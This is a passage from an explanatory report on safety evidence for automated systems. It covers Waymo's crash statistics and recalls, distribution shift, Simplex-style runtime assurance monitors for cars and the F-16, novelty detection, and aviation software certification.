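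Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose automated cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. If the improvement were only 5 percent, it would need 215 billion. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and more than 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent reduction in injuries.

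When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total for the first four areas at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so Waymo added about 92 million miles in those four areas in six months, more than eight times the pace of the hypothetical fleet.

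Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate safety before releasing the cars. Waymo's total is consistent with this, because Waymo accumulated most of those miles after it began carrying passengers.

### Fewer injuries

To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo uses police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For its own crashes, it uses the reports that operators of automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

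Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with injuries, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected at the human rate. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected. Chance alone cannot explain differences this large. If the human rates are right, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the reductions are 79 to 85 percent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for the serious ones.

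The reduction varies by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 | −59% |
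| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total if its rate falls by more than the overall rate. Here the front-to-rear rate fell by less, so its share grew, which does not mean that Waymo's cars have more of these crashes per mile. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so these totals cannot show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, or whether the cars brake in ways that drivers behind them don't expect.

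The results come from Waymo's own research, but outsiders have checked some of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo lets anyone download the data and match its crashes to the regulator's records. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), separate analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

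### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. This national estimate may be wrong for Waymo's cities, but without any correction the human figure would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 percent lower.

The number of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent. Unlike the number of injuries, this count isn't lowered by Waymo's cars travelling empty between passengers, because their airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

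It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined the effect of older cars in a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than human-driven cars overall. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the other cars explains very little of the difference.

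Nobody has done the same for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also has no data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its results therefore show that replacing average driving with its taxis in these areas reduces injuries, but not whether, or by how much, the taxis outperform a careful driver. Average driving is probably the more relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, because it reflects the drivers already on its roads.

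### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million, which applies only if nobody has died. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two.

Any fatal Waymo crash would be among the company's three most serious. Even if none of the three was fatal, the record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is just above the national rate. If each of the three killed one person, the observed rate would be about the same as the national rate.

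The national rate is also only a rough comparison for a city taxi. It covers freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, and it measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one vehicle involved in a crash per 100 miles. The rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets Waymo uses could therefore be quite different from 1.09.

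The fall in serious injuries is an indirect reason to expect fewer deaths, since many fatal crashes are more violent versions of crashes that injure people. Another comes from a study in which Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because human drivers had caused these crashes, the simulation could not reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

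Kalra and Paddock's figures in the billions of miles apply to small improvements. Two deaths or fewer in 580 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's death rate is lower than the national one. If its true rate is 80 percent lower, Waymo has about an 87 percent chance of that result. At its pace in early 2026, it would reach that distance in less than two years.

### The stopped school buses

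In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive past to clear the road, an error the design had not caused before. Each function had a sensible purpose, but together they created a danger, an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity.

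In October, Waymo's engineers identified why its cars were passing stopped school buses, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected cars. By then the cars had received 12 citations related to this behaviour, though none had hit anyone. The Austin school district counted 19 cases in all, according to NPR. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

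Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district recorded five more cases in November after Waymo said it had made updates. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the district wanted it to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later case, from January. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

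The September failure came from the system's design, specifically how prediction and the rule about priority vehicles worked together. Perception does not seem to have been at fault, since the car had already slowed for the bus. In January, the car could not identify what it was looking at without help, and the design let one wrong answer from a person send it past the bus. The company's monitoring found the first problem within weeks, but its testing had missed it before release, and its repair did not cover every way the car could make the same mistake.

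A proof might have caught the September fault. "Stay stopped while a detected school bus has its stop arm out" is easy to write as a requirement, and checking the planning software against it would probably have exposed the conflict with the rule about priority vehicles. Such a proof would not have helped in January, when the car was acting on false information. The recall report does not identify which functions were learned, so the case is better evidence about complex systems that contain learned components than about learning itself.

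On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the update was complete. This shows that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped, because the period since the update is much longer than the roughly two months between the faulty software's wide release and the end of the update, and Waymo has been driving more. Reuters quotes Waymo as saying that its cars have had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although part of the period was summer holiday, and a car gets a citation only if someone notices and reports the violation.

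None of these incidents affects Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record even if its cars repeatedly did something that would eventually kill a child.

### Floods and roadworks

Waymo recalled its software twice more in the first half of 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars may slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. As in the first school bus incident, the software had evidence of the hazard but responded badly. Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps the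 same day, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because they might enter closed-off work areas on freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the problem as a software defect. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few miles on them, so a good record on city streets was weak evidence of how the system would handle freeway work areas.

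In a third official inquiry, NHTSA is investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a place where children were being dropped off, including whether it kept to the speed limit. The car may have reacted faster at the last moment than a person would have and still have been going too fast beforehand. A count of injuries cannot separate the effect of its reaction from the effect of its earlier speed.

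### Why old miles count for less

A driving record predicts future performance only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same, and Waymo keeps changing both. Littlewood's cautious assessor would discard the old record after a software change and start again. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too little data for each release. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking and similar features often pool data from several manufacturers.

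The release that caused the school-bus problem was in service for eleven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. At 2 million miles a week, the figure NHTSA gave for that year, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have had about 83 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo at its usual rate about 15, so it would soon be obvious if a release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers would have had only between four and five crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so Waymo could show that it was safer on this measure only if it had none. Even 22 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, which is more than twelve times the national figure. Each release is replaced too soon for its record to show whether it is deadlier than the one before.

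Discarding all the miles driven on earlier software is probably too strict, since most of the software does not change in an update and Waymo tests each release before using it. Insurers use a compromise called credibility weighting, which gives less weight to a record that is short or less relevant. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this idea to automated cars that move into new operating conditions. But the weight is partly a matter of judgement, and a small change to the code can have a large effect, as the August release shows.

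Using a system in a new city changes its inputs but not its program. The National Academies call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen because the training data left out some conditions or came from a simulator, or because once-rare cases have become common. In one example, a program meant to distinguish bears from dogs had learned to detect snow in the background. It could have performed well for years in places where bears appeared in snow and dogs did not.

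Waymo's injury-crash rate has so far been fairly steady across cities, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is some reason to expect a good result in another warm American city, but a much weaker reason to expect one in a place with heavy snow, because none of the five areas gets much snow.

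A change in the law can have the same effect even if the car and its surroundings stay the same. If a state required traffic to stop for a new kind of vehicle, a self-driving car that had behaved correctly for millions of miles could start breaking the law the day the rule took effect. Human drivers would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would vary, while cars running the same software would all tend to make the same one.

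### Medical images and different patients

Distribution shift is also a familiar problem in medicine. The National Academies describe imaging systems trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Training reduces the total number of errors, so a system can achieve a low error rate by doing well on common cases, even if it does badly on rare ones. If those rare cases are common at the new hospital, the error rate rises.

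Suppose a system misses 2 percent of tumours of a common type and 20 percent of a rarer type. If the rarer type makes up 5 percent of tumours at one hospital, the system misses 2.9 percent overall. If it makes up 40 percent at another, the same system misses 9.2 percent. The first hospital's figure was correct, but it does not apply to the second because the mix of tumours differs.

Such a decline may be harder to notice than a dangerous car. A crash is public and immediate, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for months, and a doctor might have missed it too. Problems with even conventional medical equipment have been poorly reported. A hospital that wants to know how well a system works on its own patients has to check a sample of the results against later diagnoses, including scans classified as healthy, because counting complaints or recalls would miss most of the errors.

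### Whether a good record is enough

The case for accepting a good field record without a proof is strong when the alternative is dangerous. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same miles, and nobody has proved that human drivers are safe either. Waymo also cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, early release would prevent more harm. The National Academies note that tolerable risk depends on how new a technology is, and that setting it too low can hold back innovation.

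The case against is that a software fault can affect every car that runs it. A person who misunderstands the law on school buses makes one car dangerous, but when Waymo's software had that fault, 3,067 cars had it. The usual statistics treat crashes as independent events, but cars that share software, maps and remote staff could fail together, for instance after a bad update. Kalra and Paddock also mention crashes caused by cyberattacks, which could affect many cars at once.

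Suppose that a shared failure happens on average once in ten years and kills 100 people. For a fleet driving 184 million miles a year, about Waymo's recent pace, those 10 deaths a year on average add 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. Yet the fleet would have an 86 percent chance of driving for eighteen months, or about 276 million miles, without the failure occurring, and its record could look better than that of human drivers throughout that time.

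There is no evidence that Waymo's cars have such a flaw, and any system might have one, so a regulator who refused systems on that basis would have to refuse them all. The example does show why a low crash rate cannot rule out such a flaw. An advantage of shared software is that it can be repaired quickly. Waymo was able to repair its whole fleet within two weeks of starting the school-bus update, and nobody could retrain every human driver that fast. But in that case, near misses had given Waymo weeks of warning. A failure that first appeared in thousands of cars on the same afternoon would leave no time for an update.

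## Limiting the harm an unproved component can do

Designers can protect people from a learned component by accepting that it will make mistakes and arranging the rest of the system so that those mistakes do little damage. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks similarly protected patients from its faulty software.

The simplest way to limit the harm is to remove the hazard. A warehouse robot that works behind a fence cannot run over someone on the other side, however badly its vision system performs. If the machine must share space with people, designers can limit what the component can do. For example, if a learned component chooses insulin doses, a few lines of ordinary code could cap them. The cap would prevent a massive overdose but not a smaller dose that is wrong for the patient. Durand and colleagues' aircraft landing system limits the output of its camera's neural network in a similar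 way.

Using different types of sensor helps when one fails for a reason that does not affect the others. A lidar supplies its own light, so it can detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses at night. But fog impairs both, so engineers cannot assume that different sensors fail independently, just as they cannot assume it of separately written programs.

### Restricting where a system may operate

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A narrow domain makes the system's task easier. For example, a car that only parks itself in a car park can drive slowly and never has to join a motorway.

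Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive a domain for such a car from its hazards. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian behind another object, and trace the events that could lead to it. They then list the conditions that make those events more likely, including rain, fog, speed and poor light, and give each a measurable scale. For example, the thickest of their five grades of fog has visibility below 60 metres.

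They also had a program learn the limits from simulated drives, and the result shows why engineers need to review such limits. One rule puts speeds above 44 km/h outside the domain. For the same light, fog and sun, another rule permits speeds above 57 km/h if no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. Either the rules contradict each other, or together they allow the car to drive at 60 km/h but not at 50.

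The restriction works only if the car can detect when it is leaving its domain. A satellite receiver can usually establish whether the car is on a motorway, but judging whether there is too much fog may take a camera and another learned component. The National Academies point out that this component's errors can also threaten safety. If its developers make it too sensitive, the car will not drive on clear days, and if they make it not sensitive enough, the car will drive into fog.

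### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, checked monitor hands control to a backup when an unproved component nears a dangerous state. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a runtime assurance system. An untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot, does the normal work. A backup controller performs a simple safe action, such as braking. The monitor checks each command from the untrusted controller, and a switch passes on either that command or the backup's.

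The monitor must check whether the system can remain safe, not just whether it is safe now. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore uses a safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can avoid an accident indefinitely. A car's state is its position and speed, and its safe set contains the states in which it still has room to stop.

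At each check, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would produce by the next check. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

- If the predicted state is in the safe set, use the untrusted controller's command.
- Otherwise, use the backup controller's command.

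To prove that this works, suppose the system is in the safe set. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is also in the safe set, because the monitor has checked that. If the monitor rejects it, the backup controller keeps the system in the safe set. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the system never leaves it.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the untrusted controller works. Developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof, whereas a change to the software makes an old driving record less relevant. But the guarantee holds only under several conditions:

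1. The system starts in the safe set.
2. From every state in the set, the backup controller can keep the system there with the braking, steering or thrust that the machine really has.
3. The monitor's measurements are accurate to within a known error.
4. The monitor's predictions allow for everything that could happen before the next check.
5. The monitor, switch and backup controller respond in time, even if the untrusted controller crashes or overloads the computer.

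Engineers can calculate the safe set of a simple machine in advance. For a more complicated machine, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at each check to see whether it would end safely. Hobbs and colleagues explain that even the backup controller can then be unproved, because the monitor checks each escape path it proposes and keeps the last one that passed. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the system follows the stored one.

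### Stopping a car in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), takes half a second to react and can brake at 5 m/s². At speed v, with delay L and braking a, it needs a distance of

d = vL + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore act before the clear distance ahead falls below 50 metres plus any sensing error. Suppose the sensor can overstate the distance by 2 metres, and the monitor checks ten times a second, during which the car travels 2 metres between checks. The monitor can then let the car continue at a steady speed only if the reading is at least 54 metres.

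The threshold also depends on the command. If the untrusted controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be going faster at the next check and will need 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor must reject the command if the reading is below 55.4 metres. At a reading of 55 metres, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate.

These figures depend on the assumed braking deceleration. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still used 5 m/s² and did not brake until the obstacle was 50 metres away, the car would hit it at about 14 metres per second. A monitor that always used the wet-road value would avoid this crash but brake much too early in dry weather.

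Early intervention has other drawbacks. A monitor that treated every object as stationary would brake for a lorry 40 metres ahead even if the lorry was moving as fast as the car. Sudden full braking is uncomfortable for passengers, and repeated switching between controllers can wear out equipment. Another type of runtime assurance, called active set invariance filtering, changes the untrusted controller's command only as much as safety requires. This makes interventions smoother but needs more computation.

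Stopping may also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An airliner cannot stop in the air. Its backup controller could fly it in a safe circle, but only until the fuel runs out, so someone would still have to land the plane.

### A monitor with its own eyes

The monitor cannot enforce a 50-metre limit unless it detects the obstacle. If it relied on the car's neural network to find obstacles, it would miss every one the network missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the monitor a separate lidar program with no learned parts.

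Investigators had published reports on four fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three, the system had not detected a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The lidar program avoids that mistake because it does not classify objects. It only needs to detect where something solid is to avoid a collision.

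The program works by comparing neighbouring laser points. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is nearly level, so a sharp rise indicates an obstacle. From the angles of the laser beams, engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at each distance. If the program can reliably detect the relevant obstacles at distance D, the highest safe speed is

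v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With the earlier figures for braking and delay and a distance of 50 metres, this gives 20 metres per second again.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 163 of them as missed, but the researchers inspected these and concluded that the program had detected them all. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into pieces. This is a good result, but it relies on the researchers' own inspection. The test also covered far fewer than 7,565 different obstacles, because the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames.

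In simulation, the neural network was made to miss a stationary car ahead. The formula gave a safe speed of 17.7 metres per second, below which the monitor prevented collisions as effectively as immediate braking did. This limit implies a reliable detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The gaps between laser beams widen with distance, so a beam may pass over a low obstacle far away.

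The limit also assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds. The researchers measured computation times of up to 0.048 seconds for the monitor, which would reduce the safe speed to about 17.4 metres per second. The difference is small here, but a guarantee must assume the worst-case delay.

Fog could have a much larger effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze reduces a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. With the braking and delay from the earlier example, a lidar with a range of 75 metres would allow a speed of 25 metres per second in clear air, 6.5 in haze and 1.2 in dense fog. The rule probably exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that absorption by the air limits the range in clear weather, when in practice the returning light weakens mostly because it spreads out.

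The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The detection bound applies only to the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and remove noise, and an error in them could discard a real obstacle.

The monitor brakes only if the neural network has missed the obstacle. If the network has detected a deer, the monitor leaves the decision to the main driving software, even if the car then hits the deer. The researchers chose this design because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving or stopping in traffic, and the monitor has no way to determine which is safer. The monitor therefore offers no protection when the software detects a hazard but responds badly, as Waymo's did with school buses and flooded roads.

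### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

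Hobbs and colleagues report that preventing collisions ranked last among the main requirements for a fighter aircraft's collision-avoidance system, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because a pilot who distrusts the system can turn it off. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. They concluded that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds. To avoid interfering with the pilot, the system also gives no protection during landing or in-flight refuelling.

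The rescue shows that runtime assurance can work on a real aircraft, but not how well it would work with a neural network. On the F-16, the untrusted controller is a trained pilot who rarely needs rescuing, while a learned controller might come close to the edge of the safe set many times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent. If that means it fails 2 percent of the times an aircraft needs it, an aircraft that needs it once a year has a 2 percent chance of crashing each year, and one that needs it ten times an hour would crash after about five hours on average. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as additional protection, not as a reason to fly a controller that nobody has any confidence in.

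### Letting the monitor use learned information

*Perception Simplex* can stop a car when there is no danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the neural network missed a stationary obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The car could have driven past, but the monitor stopped it in nine of ten runs.

The 2026 design is meant to reduce these stops by letting the monitor and the learned software exchange information. The monitor uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. The monitor also alerts the driving software to obstacles that the software has missed, so that it can plan a new path. If the new path is still unsafe, the monitor brakes.

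The researchers first tested the use of lane information, with ten runs for each design and position of the obstacle:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

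Lane information clearly helped, although the neural network alone completed every route and was faster. The case for safety depends on the proof, because ten runs are far too few to support a claim about safety. With no collisions in ten runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The driving software can plan a new path without weakening the proof, because the monitor checks that path. Using the neural network's lane estimates is riskier, and safety standards normally forbid a verified monitor from relying on unproved information. Bansal and colleagues prove that using these estimates preserves the guarantee if lane detection is correct and lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. They also assume that the sensors work, obstacles do not move and a safe action is always available.

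They defend the assumption about lanes by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But the car is in more danger if obstacle detection fails at the same time. Let p be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action, q the probability that the missed obstacle does if the monitor fails to correct it, and r the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the paper's model gives these probabilities of an unsafe action:

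- Perception Simplex: p
- Synergistic Simplex: p + qr(1 − p)
- Neural network alone: p + q(1 − p)

If p, q and r are all one half, the results are 50, 62.5 and 75 percent. The extra term represents a new failure mode, in which the monitor wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane and releases the throttle when it should brake. The paper acknowledges this extra risk but also says that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes.

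The combination may not be rare either. In the experiment, one neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar scene could cause both to fail. The proof's condition does not rule out such a common cause.

The neural network in this experiment could not accept information from the monitor, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an undetected obstacle in its lane. They have not tested both exchanges in one car, so it is unclear how well the two would work together.

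### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that detects obstacles cannot catch every mistake a learned component might make. The National Academies therefore recommend giving each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data for the component to handle reliably.

These detectors make mistakes for the same reason the components do. A network learns only the features it needs for its task. If it has to distinguish only lorries from motorcycles, it may learn little except size, and may then fail to distinguish a fallen tree as big as a lorry from an ordinary lorry. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data contains every kind of variation that matters.

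Testing has a similar weakness. Developers can leave some known types of object out of the training data and measure how often the detector picks them up. That rate applies to future objects only if the omitted types represent them well, which nobody can check before the system goes into service.

False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of those images but raises an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary ones. In a million images, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. With a camera that takes ten images a second, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of them, but not those caused by an odd shadow that stays in view for two seconds.

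Another option is for the component to report how certain it is. Its estimates are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that when it reports 99 percent certainty, it is right 99 percent of the time. But estimates that are well calibrated on average can be far off under particular conditions. Suppose a component reports 99 percent certainty on every image, and 1 percent of the images come from night driving. If it is right on 99.5 percent of the daytime images, it can be wrong on about half of the night images and still be well calibrated overall.

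Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance address this by including current conditions in the estimate. They use a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to combine measurements of weather and light with uncertainty about the neural network and its training data. This could lower the component's reported confidence at night, but the model still needs reliable figures for how much darkness affects performance.

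Imperfect detectors are more useful if the response to an alarm is mild. In an example from the National Academies, a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it slows down and moves closer for a better view. At night it can also turn up its headlights. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, whereas an emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

### When safeguards interfere with each other

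Every safeguard adds parts to the system, and these parts can interact. The National Academies show a typical architecture for an automated car with eight vision components. If each processed ten images a second and had a novelty detector that gave a false alarm on one image in 10,000, the car could have about 29 false alarms an hour.

Safeguards can also require opposite actions. A rule that a self-driving car must stop when it is unsure may conflict with a rule that it must keep out of the way of a fire engine. A system that makes an aircraft descend to avoid other aircraft could cause it to hit the ground.

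Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such conflicts. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System accounts for the ground and other aircraft together and chooses a manoeuvre that avoids both. This gives better results than separate systems but greatly increases cost and development time. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the monitors separate and uses a switch to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This makes each monitor easier to verify but the switch harder. The aircraft may also enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground.

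Protecting the safeguards themselves requires more parts. Auto GCAS needs checks on its navigation data, because a wrong reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It also needs rules for when not to act, such as during refuelling.

Safeguards can therefore bring back some of the complexity they were meant to contain. Simplex still has an advantage because engineers need to prove only the monitor, switch and backup controller, which can be much simpler than the main controller. This advantage shrinks as designers add features to reduce unnecessary interventions. If the monitor uses lane information, for example, the car stops less often, but the monitor's decisions again depend partly on a neural network. A fence around a robot needs no sensors or switching rule and never gives a false alarm, so designers have good reason to try to remove the hazard before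 they add a monitor.

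## What standards and specialists accept as evidence

Before people can board a new aircraft or ride in a driverless car, someone has to decide whether its tests, proofs and safeguards are good enough. Regulators usually decide by reference to a standard, which records what experienced manufacturers, engineers and officials agreed to accept. A standard that recommends proof is therefore expert opinion in favour of proof, which is weaker evidence than an experiment such as the compiler tests.

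### What aviation asks of its most critical code

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software on its own, because many dangers come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. The manufacturer analyses how each function could fail and how serious the failure would be, and this determines the software's level. Developers then mostly have to show that the software is correct, meaning that it meets its requirements.

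DO-178C, published in December 2011, lists the objectives developers must meet, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing each one to code and tests. According to Rapita Systems, which supplies tools for this work, Level A has 71 objectives, and developers must meet 33 of them "with independence", meaning that someone outside the development team does the checking. Level B has 69, including 21 with independence.

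The permitted failure rates for the two levels are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour. It is not obvious why two more objectives and extra independent checking should make failures a hundred times rarer. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) quotes a warning from the previous version, DO-178B, that a software level does not imply a failure rate. But the levels come from a safety analysis that does use failure rates, so the standard leaves a gap between the failure-rate target and the evidence it requires.

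Rushby tries to connect evidence of correctness to the chance of failure through what he calls the probability of perfection. He calculates a program's chance of failure by multiplying the chance that it is imperfect by the chance that an imperfect program fails. In his account, nuclear regulators assume that every program is imperfect and rely on testing, while aviation regulators assume that an imperfect program will fail and rely on evidence of correctness. Under the aviation assumption, Level A would have to reduce the chance that a program is imperfect to about one in a billion.

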